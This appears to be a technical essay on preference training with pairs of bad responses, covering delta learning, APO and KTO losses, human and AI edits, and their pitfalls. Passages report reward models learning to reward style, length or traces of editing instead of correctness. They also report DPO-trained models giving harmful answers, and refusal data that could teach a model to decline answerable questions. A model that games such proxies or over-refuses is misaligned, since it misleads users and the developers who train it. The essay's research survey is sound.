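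Geng and colleagues trained Tülu on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models to test how much the gap mattered. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer the 72B model's responses over those of the 32B or 14B model. In those two cases, the preferred and rejected responses both became less likely, which helps only when the responses are bad. These were much better than Tülu's own, so the researchers suspect that the training taught it to avoid good behaviour.

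Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, find instead that the quality of the chosen response matters most, and that wide gaps between the two responses help largely because they tend to come with better chosen responses. This partly agrees with Geng and colleagues' results, in which better chosen responses helped until they reached the level of the model being trained, and then made little further difference. In both-bad pairs, the chosen response is often below that level, so its quality still matters.

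### Weak responses are not necessarily bad ones

Delta learning doesn't by itself justify training on pairs of unacceptable responses, because a response can come from a weaker model than the one being trained and still be acceptable. GPT-4o gave the chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B an average score of 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for those in the original Tülu dataset. Most users would probably accept a typical response that scored 3.98.

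On school mathematics problems like those in the benchmark, at most about 22% of these pairs could be both-bad, because Qwen 2.5 3B solves 77.7% of the benchmark's problems. The share would be that high only if the smaller model failed every problem that the 3B model failed. If their failures were independent, it would be about 8%. The gains may therefore come mostly from pairs with at least one correct answer.

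### What the theorem assumes

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works for a much simpler learner. A *student* sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary in a space with many dimensions. Two *teachers* do the same with different boundaries. For each point, training makes the student favour the better teacher's label over the worse teacher's.

Let α_0, α_c and α_r measure how closely the boundaries of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, a training step moves the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one by the same amount. Whatever the teachers' absolute level, that difference points partly in the right direction. Training improves the student if

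$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 \times E,$$

where E measures how far the errors in that difference line up with errors the student already makes. The left side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. In a space with many dimensions, errors in random directions hardly ever line up, so E is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs will help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. Training also has to stop in time, before the student absorbs too many of the teachers' errors.

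Assuming that errors are random is optimistic for language models, because they learn from much the same text. An error that both teachers make equally cancels out, as a shared flaw does in a reward model, so it does no harm. Harm comes from a bad habit that the student already has and that is stronger in the better teacher than in the worse one.

The theorem also doesn't cover pairs in which both responses are bad. With only two classes, teachers that are both wrong about a point give it the same label, so the student learns nothing from it. The student learns only from points where one teacher is right and the other is wrong. With the 70% and 60% teachers and randomly directed errors, the better teacher is right on about 61% of those points. The theorem therefore explains how a student can learn from very noisy right-over-wrong labels, but a comparison between two failures needs a different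 argument.

### Olmo 3 and the 2026 replications

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used delta learning to train its reasoning models. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. A 7B development model averaged 70.3 before this stage. Further supervised training on the chosen responses lowered its average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9, with losses on a few benchmarks such as instruction following. The chosen responses came from a strong model, since Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on the same tests. The result therefore supports training on the contrast between responses when imitating the chosen ones no longer helps, but it is little evidence about pairs in which both responses are bad.

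Poor results after DPO can come from the training set-up as well as from the preference pairs. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on pairs reused from Olmo 3 at first made the model less accurate. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among them was disrupting training at DPO's very low learning rate, and switching it off solved the problem.

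Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly testing pairs of two bad responses in *Decomposing the Delta*. They had Nemotron-4B write solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems and built four datasets from them: correct solutions preferred over incorrect ones, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They then trained a larger model, Nemotron-8B, on each dataset.

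The larger model scored about 71.1% on mathematics before training. Correct-over-incorrect pairs raised this to 73.0%, the best result, and incorrect-over-incorrect pairs raised it to 71.9%, the worst. Pairs in which a wrong answer was labeled better than a right one also helped, so some of the gain must come from something other than correctness. Lee and colleagues think it comes from the quality of the reasoning, which can be good even when the final answer is wrong. It may also be a general effect of training on another model's solutions. In Geng and colleagues' experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, reversing the labels turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

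Lee and colleagues also found support for delta learning. Unchecked pairs from two weak reasoning models helped about as much as pairs of checked answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1. When a language model rated the reasoning in each pair, the 5,000 pairs with the widest rating gaps worked about as well as all 16,500. The most useful rating criterion was whether each step followed from the one before.

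Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took a dataset whose pairs came from many models and a language-model judge, and regenerated all the responses with Qwen3 4B and 0.6B. Three of the first six models they trained got worse, and the others stayed the same or gained far less than they had from the original data. The original dataset raised the average score of a seventh model, OLMo 2 1B, by 4.8 points, while datasets from single pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average.

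They blame style. Suppose a formatting habit, such as bold text, appears in a share p_c of the larger model's responses and p_r of the smaller model's. Someone who sees only whether each response has bold text, and guesses when they can't tell, can then pick the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If the larger model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, bold text alone is enough to pick out the larger model's response in 75% of pairs, guessing at random when both or neither use it. Collecting more pairs from the same two models won't reduce that figure. The policy can lower its loss by using bold text more often. In the Qwen data, the chosen response was the longer one in 82% of pairs. For another pair of models, a classifier given only formatting could perfectly separate their answers to school mathematics problems.

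When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of four trained models did better than with single pairs. The results stayed well below those from the judged data, so style may be only part of the explanation. Curci and colleagues got negative results and Geng and colleagues got positive ones, but they used different trained models, prompts and pairings, and nobody has yet shown which difference matters most. The warning is still serious for both-bad pairs, because style may be the only consistent difference between two equally useless answers.

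*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against known answers. Only 18% to 24% of the pairs contained one right and one wrong answer. In the rest, both were right or both were wrong. In the mixed pairs, the label favoured the right answer 84% to 89% of the time on search tasks but only about 66% of the time on reasoning. One pairing also lowered a stronger model's score by 1.3 points on a test of multi-step questions.

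### Losses that push both responses down

DPO can lower the probability of both responses, but the developer doesn't control whether it does. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed *anchored preference optimization* (APO) to give developers that control. In their example, a model that usually writes responses worth 9 out of 10 trains on pairs that score 8 and 6, so raising the probability of the 8 would make the model worse. This is a realistic worry, since models weaker than Llama 3 8B wrote about 80% of the winning responses in UltraFeedback.

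APO has two main versions, which use the same rewards as DPO:

$$L_{\text{zero}} = -\mathrm{sigmoid}(r(w)) + \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(l)),$$

$$L_{\text{down}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(w)) - \mathrm{sigmoid}(r(w) - r(l)).$$

APO-zero makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, so it suits pairs with a good chosen response. In APO-down, the first term lowers the chosen response's reward, and the second keeps the rejected response's reward below that. This suits pairs in which both responses are bad, because training makes both less likely and lowers the likelihood of the worse one most.

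KTO, which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't need pairs. Each response carries its own label, desirable or undesirable, and a developer can mark both responses in a both-bad pair as undesirable. Apart from a weighting factor, the loss for an undesirable response y is

$$L = 1 - \mathrm{sigmoid}(z - r(y)),$$

where z reflects how far the policy as a whole has moved from its starting point. The loss falls as the response becomes less likely relative to that general movement.

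The next table shows the two rewards after ten training steps of size 1 on one pair of bad responses, assuming that training can change each reward separately and that z is fixed at zero.

| Loss | Reward of the chosen response | Reward of the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | +1.51 | −1.51 |
| APO-zero | +1.91 | −1.91 |
| APO-down | −0.47 | −2.01 |
| KTO, both undesirable | −1.91 | −1.91 |

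KTO discards the annotator's ranking, just as a "neither" vote does, while APO-down keeps it. If the ranking is close to random, discarding it loses little information, and KTO is the safer choice. If several annotators agree on which response is worse, APO-down uses more of their judgment. Both methods need an absolute judgment as well as a comparison, because applying them to a pair with a good chosen response would teach the policy to avoid that response.

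Neither method determines what the policy should output instead. Lowering the probability of both 8pm and 10pm frees probability for 5am, but also for 11am and any other output. Mixing such pairs with others that contain an acceptable response therefore seems wise.

There is little direct evidence on this question. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared five training methods, including DPO and KTO, on four datasets, and a version of APO did best on each. But none of the datasets consisted of pairs of bad responses, and their strongest result came from pairs in which a more capable model had revised the response. Lee and colleagues preferred DPO to KTO after preliminary tests, but those tests used pairs in which a more capable model had written the chosen response.

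### Testing the pairs before relying on them

A pair of bad responses is most likely to help if one is clearly better for a reason that matters to users. Developers can check this on a sample by having several people compare the responses and rate each one, then train only on the pairs whose ratings differ widely. They should also test how well a simple classifier predicts the labels from length and formatting alone. If it does almost as well as the annotators, the policy can learn style instead of substance.

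The labels have to be right more often than not. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that if people would actually prefer the rejected response, the update pushes the policy towards worse responses. Collecting several votes on each pair can catch many of these errors. A more informative test is to train three copies of the policy: one on the original labels, one on reversed labels and one on random labels. If all three improve by the same amount, the annotators' rankings contributed nothing.

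Continuing the change from the worse response to the better one must also lead to an acceptable response. If the better response gives a shorter path, shortening it further leads towards the shortest path and can't overshoot it. If the responses are 8pm and 10pm, giving later times reaches the right answer only by luck, and then goes past it. Other changes, such as making a wrong answer more polite, don't lead to an acceptable response at all. Developers can't easily predict which kind of change the policy will learn, so they should train on a small batch, sample responses to prompts that weren't used in training, and have people judge whether each response is acceptable. They should also track the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses during training. When both fall, the pairs are working if the share of acceptable responses rises. Otherwise, the policy is probably just producing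 other unacceptable responses.

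## When should someone write a better response instead?

Training a policy to avoid both 8pm and 10pm doesn't teach it the right answer. If an annotator writes one, such as "5am the next day" in winter, the Singapore prompt gives the developer three new pieces of training data:

- a pair in which 5am the next day beats 10pm;
- a pair in which 5am the next day beats 8pm;
- a demonstration, which supervised training can teach the policy to imitate.

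Both new pairs compare an acceptable response with an unacceptable one, so they connect the good responses to the bad ones. The developer can also stop using 10pm as an example to imitate.

Correcting an existing response can work better than replacing it. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, suppose an editor corrects only the result of response A, which shows its working but gets the answer wrong. The edited response and A share the same working, so comparing them changes only the weight of "wrong". After one training step on A over B (wrong, no working) and two on the edited response over A, the edited response scores 0.5, C (correct, no working) 0, A −0.38 and B −0.88, which is a sensible order. Comparing A with C instead also lowered the weight of "working", which pushed A below B.

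### Which responses get an edit

Meta made editing a routine part of annotation for its Llama 3 models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had annotators rank two responses, then encouraged them to improve the preferred one by editing it or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some prompts therefore had three responses, ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen and rejected, and Meta trained its reward model on all three.

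Some developers ask annotators to edit a response when both fail. According to the *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company Baichuan requires annotators to modify the answer if even the best response falls below its standard. Meta had a similar rule for tool use, where the model calls a search engine or runs code. Annotators chose between two messages or, if both had major problems, edited one. The conversation then continued from that message, so an uncorrected mistake could have spoiled every later step.

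Other rules miss some of the pairs that most need a better response. *Command A* (2025) describes how annotators at the AI company Cohere rated two responses and improved the higher-rated one only if it was below the top rating. They did not edit ties, even when both responses were useless, and Cohere also left ties out of its preference pairs.

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA had three to five annotators write feedback on each response, then passed the feedback to a separate group of editors. The team excluded responses that most annotators had rated "not helpful", because these would need rewriting from scratch. The finished dataset contains edits of 14,461 responses. Baichuan's rule is a better one to follow for a developer who wants to repair pairs in which both responses are bad, provided that editors may start afresh when little in the response is worth keeping.

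Meta's experience with code suggests that repairing hard examples is worth the effort. Meta first kept only coding examples that earlier versions of Llama 3 had given full marks for correctness and style. Benchmark results fell, mainly because this filter removed a disproportionate share of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised some responses to the hardest prompts until they passed the filter, and this gave the best results. These examples were for supervised training, but discarding preference pairs in which both responses are unacceptable can remove hard prompts in much the same way.

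### Revise the response or get a new one?

A stronger model can also write the better response, either by revising the policy's attempt or by answering the prompt from scratch. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared these two approaches in the paper that introduced anchored losses. Their revision method, *contrastive learning from AI revisions* (CLAIR), has the stronger model improve a response while changing as little as possible. In one example, Llama 3 8B wrote that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three and kept the answer's outline, but also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital.

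The researchers built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts and used each to train Llama 3 8B with five methods. The table shows the gains in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of hard questions with known answers. "Shared words" is the average share of a pair's words that appear in both responses.

| Chosen over rejected response | Shared words | Largest gain, best method | Largest gain, DPO |
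|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the policy's response | 43% | 7.65 | 0.55 |
| Two responses from the policy, ranked by a judge | 39% | 4.65 | 4.00 |
| Two responses from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | 2.70 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the policy's response | 24% | 2.45 | −5.00 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both the first and last rows, so a stronger author alone can't explain why the revisions worked. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues credit the close match between the two responses, which leaves fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn.

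The advantage depends heavily on the training method. With DPO, the revisions did worse than ranked pairs of the policy's own responses on this version of the benchmark, and about equally well on a later one. The table also reports the best of 18 checkpoints from each training run. The best average gain over all 18 was 2.9 points for revisions and 1.6 for the policy's own pairs. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the policy's own pairs did better. Because CLAIR revised both good and bad responses, the experiment doesn't show how well it works on prompts where every attempt fails.

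### People mark the faults and the model fixes them

Annotators don't have to write the correction themselves. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked and say why. Llama 3.1 8B, which had written the responses, then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. The researchers trained the same model on different kinds of data from this process, had people compare the results, and summarised the comparisons as Elo ratings, in which a higher number means more wins.

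| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 1383 |
| Full rewrites, imitation only | 1377 |
| One original response over another | 1465 |
| First edit over the original | 1525 |
| Full rewrite over the original | 1612 |
| Each edit over the previous version | 1634 |

The gap between full rewrites and ordinary preference pairs corresponds to full rewrites winning about 70% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because it comes from 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, and the two best methods are too close to rank. Imitating the rewrites didn't help, which isn't very surprising with only 277 of them.

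Annotators took 455 seconds to mark passages in two responses and compare them, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds they took to compare them without marking. But they rarely marked the same passages, so each rewrite mostly fixes what one person noticed. NVIDIA reduces this problem by giving its editors feedback from three people.

Feedback seems to matter most on hard prompts. Wang and colleagues trained one model to edit responses with feedback and another to edit them without it. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the responses scored 85.0 before editing, 86.4 after editing with feedback and 84.5 after editing without it, though these differences are within the margin of error. Editing without feedback did better on AlpacaEval, which has easier prompts.

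The prompts in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment included a source document, so the model could use it to correct its mistakes. Highlighting a mistake is less useful when the model hasn't learned the right answer and has no source that contains it.

### Cost, correctness and distance from the policy

A new answer from a stronger model is usually the cheapest option because people only have to check it. Having people mark the faults adds some annotation time, and having them write the correction adds more. A developer whose own model is already the strongest has no stronger model to use. Cohere found that code examples generated by larger models improved only its smaller models, and that its most capable coding models still needed human annotation and variations on existing examples.

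Human-written answers aren't always more accurate than model responses. Cohere's evaluators found that the best of several models' responses could match or beat the human-written reference answers in many multilingual datasets. The company still kept human-written answers for prompts on which its models failed, and those are the prompts where a pair of unacceptable responses is most likely to need a human-written replacement.

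Models can correct their own work if they get reliable feedback on their errors. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on code the model had written didn't help and could even make it worse. It then ran each program and returned any errors to the model for another attempt. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision.

The third consideration is how likely the policy is to produce the better response on its own. Suppose it answers 10pm 45% of the time and gives the correct answer once in a million attempts. If DPO makes the correct answer a thousand times as likely and leaves 10pm unchanged, the reward gap is 6.9 with β at 1, and the loss is only 0.001. Further training would change very little, even though the assistant gives the right answer only once in a thousand attempts and still says 10pm 45% of the time.

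*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) describes this problem in models that answer questions about images. When the chosen responses were corrections that the model would rarely have written, its most common errors often remained its most likely outputs after training. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) suggests first training the model to imitate the expert revisions, which makes them more probable before DPO starts.

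Another way is to have the policy write the better response with help. In *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025), a teacher model identifies the error and writes a short hint, and the policy answers again with the hint in its instructions. The new response stays close to the policy's usual style, but someone still has to check that it is right. This closeness isn't always an advantage. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) finds that DPO needs different kinds of responses at different stages of training.

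### A reward model can learn to recognise the editor

If every edited response wins, the reward model can learn to reward signs of editing instead of what makes an answer good. Suppose an editor corrects each wrong answer and also polishes the prose. Each comparison then lowers the model's weight on wrong answers and raises its weight on polished prose by the same amount. A wrong answer in polished prose will score the same as a correct answer in unpolished prose, however many of these pairs the developer collects.

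In NVIDIA's data, edited responses to coding prompts were on average 782 characters longer than the originals, an increase of about 35%. The extra text was probably comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. These additions may well be useful, but a reward model could learn to prefer length instead. Formatting can also reveal which answer was chosen. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues point out that the chosen answers to RewardBench's maths prompts appear in a box, while the rejected ones follow the heading "Answer".

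Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, provide the clearest evidence of what a reward model learns from edits. They trained one on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and expert writers' edits of them, then compared it with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each picked the better text.

| Test pairs | Reward model | AI detector |
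|---|---|---|
| Human against AI text | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| New pairs from the editing dataset | 72.6 | 56.5 |
| Two human texts | 67.3 | 47.3 |
| Two AI responses from Chatbot Arena | 51.0 | 48.4 |

The reward model beat the detector on the two middle rows, so it had learned more than the difference between human and AI writing. But its accuracy was close to chance on pairs of AI responses, which are what a reward model has to rank when it is used to train an assistant. Noisy votes may explain some of that failure, since no system in the study got more than 60% of the Arena pairs right.

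Signs of who wrote a response are likely to be stronger when another model writes the whole response. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six small models with DPO on 10,000 prompts about safety, then tested them on harmful requests. When GPT-4o's responses were chosen and the model's own were rejected, the trained models gave seriously harmful answers 54% of the time on average, compared with 14% when a reward model ranked several of the model's own responses. A simple classifier could tell GPT-4o's responses from the model's almost perfectly, and the DPO loss fell close to zero within a few steps. The choice of data made little difference on general benchmarks.

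Part of the harm probably came from the labels, because the researchers counted every GPT-4o response as better without checking it. When a reward model instead picked the best and worst responses from a pool of eleven models that included GPT-4o, the average fell to 22%. A developer who buys answers from a stronger model should have someone compare them with the originals rather than assume they are better.

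### Small edits, edited losers and a second comparison

Small edits leave fewer traces of editing for a model to learn. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses a prompt that forbids the editing model to answer the question, improve the style or fix any error that the critique doesn't mention. Under the guidelines for *Beemo* (2024), a dataset of AI text edited by experts, editors should change 20% to 40% of a text and reject it if it needs more.

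The CLAIR results support small edits, but they don't show that small edits remove every telltale difference between the chosen and rejected responses. With DPO, training on the revisions lengthened the model's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for training on ranked pairs of its own responses. Removing known differences afterwards may not be enough either. In *More is Less*, matching the average length of the chosen and rejected responses lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%.

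Small edits also work less well for both-bad pairs than for other pairs, because a very poor response often needs more than a small change. An editor can correct a wrong time such as "10pm" in a few words, but has to replace a response written in the wrong language. An editor who fixes only the fault named in the critique may leave another serious one, so someone should check whether the result is acceptable before it is used as a demonstration.

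A second remedy is to include edited responses among the losers. In the example with polished prose, one training step that favors an edit over its original gives "polished" a weight of 0.5 and "wrong" a weight of −0.5. If the next pair has a correct winner and a wrong loser, both polished, only the weight of "wrong" changes, to −0.88. A polished wrong answer then scores −0.38, below the 0 of a plain correct one.

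Some of NVIDIA's editors had ignored the feedback and changed whatever they liked, so the team could use their bad edits as rejected responses. It paired good edits with these bad edits and, equally often, with the unedited response. It then used the pairs to train a reward model for its editing model, which had been returning about 30% of responses unchanged. After reinforcement learning with that reward model, the editing model stopped doing this. This shows that the pairs taught the model to make edits, but not that including bad edits prevented it from learning superficial features.

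The most direct check is to show the edited and original responses to a new annotator who doesn't know which is which. Chakrabarty and colleagues had nine professional writers rank three versions of 100 texts: an AI draft, a random edit by a model, and the edit their reward model scored highest out of twenty. The drafts had an average rank of 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the top-scoring edits 1.58, where 1 is best. The random edits barely beat the drafts, even though the researchers had removed any edit that scored below its draft. Labelling every edit as the winner would have added many wrong or meaningless labels.

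Preference labels can do harm even when both responses are good. In an example from *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the two answers are "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", which mean the same thing. Training a reward model to prefer one over the other can only teach it to reward phrasing.

Repeating every comparison is expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid each writer $100 per ten sets ranked, and three writers ranked each set, so the cost was $30 per draft. A developer could check a random sample of edits instead, and repeat all the comparisons only if the edits often lose.

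Developers can also test whether the finished reward model favors signs of editing. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrases the responses in its pairs and checks whether reward models still prefer the same ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) uses pairs that isolate a single feature, such as length or structure. Developers could isolate editing in the same way by polishing a wrong answer without correcting it, then checking whether it scores higher than a plain correct answer.

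### When nobody can write a correct answer

An annotator may be able to tell that both responses are wrong without being able to write a correct one. Suppose the prompt asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco in July. An annotator might know that Singapore is more than half a day ahead but forget about daylight saving, and write "5am the next day" instead of 4am. That rewrite would then be labeled better than both original responses and used as a demonstration, so the mistake could do more damage than a wrong label on the original pair. Before using a rewrite as a demonstration, the developer should have a second person check the facts, or run tests if the answer is a program.

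Some tasks are too laborious for people, even those with the knowledge to do them. Meta considered it largely impractical to have people annotate examples with very long documents, because reading them takes too long. Instead, it mainly had earlier versions of Llama 3 write those examples from short sections of each document.

When the model can't answer a factual question, the better response may be to say that it doesn't know. Meta generated questions from passages in Llama 3's training data, sampled several answers to each and checked them against the passage. If the answers were consistently informative but wrong, Meta used Llama 3 to write a refusal for training. A developer who reuses such refusals for a new model should first check whether that model can answer the questions, or training will teach it to decline questions it would have got right.
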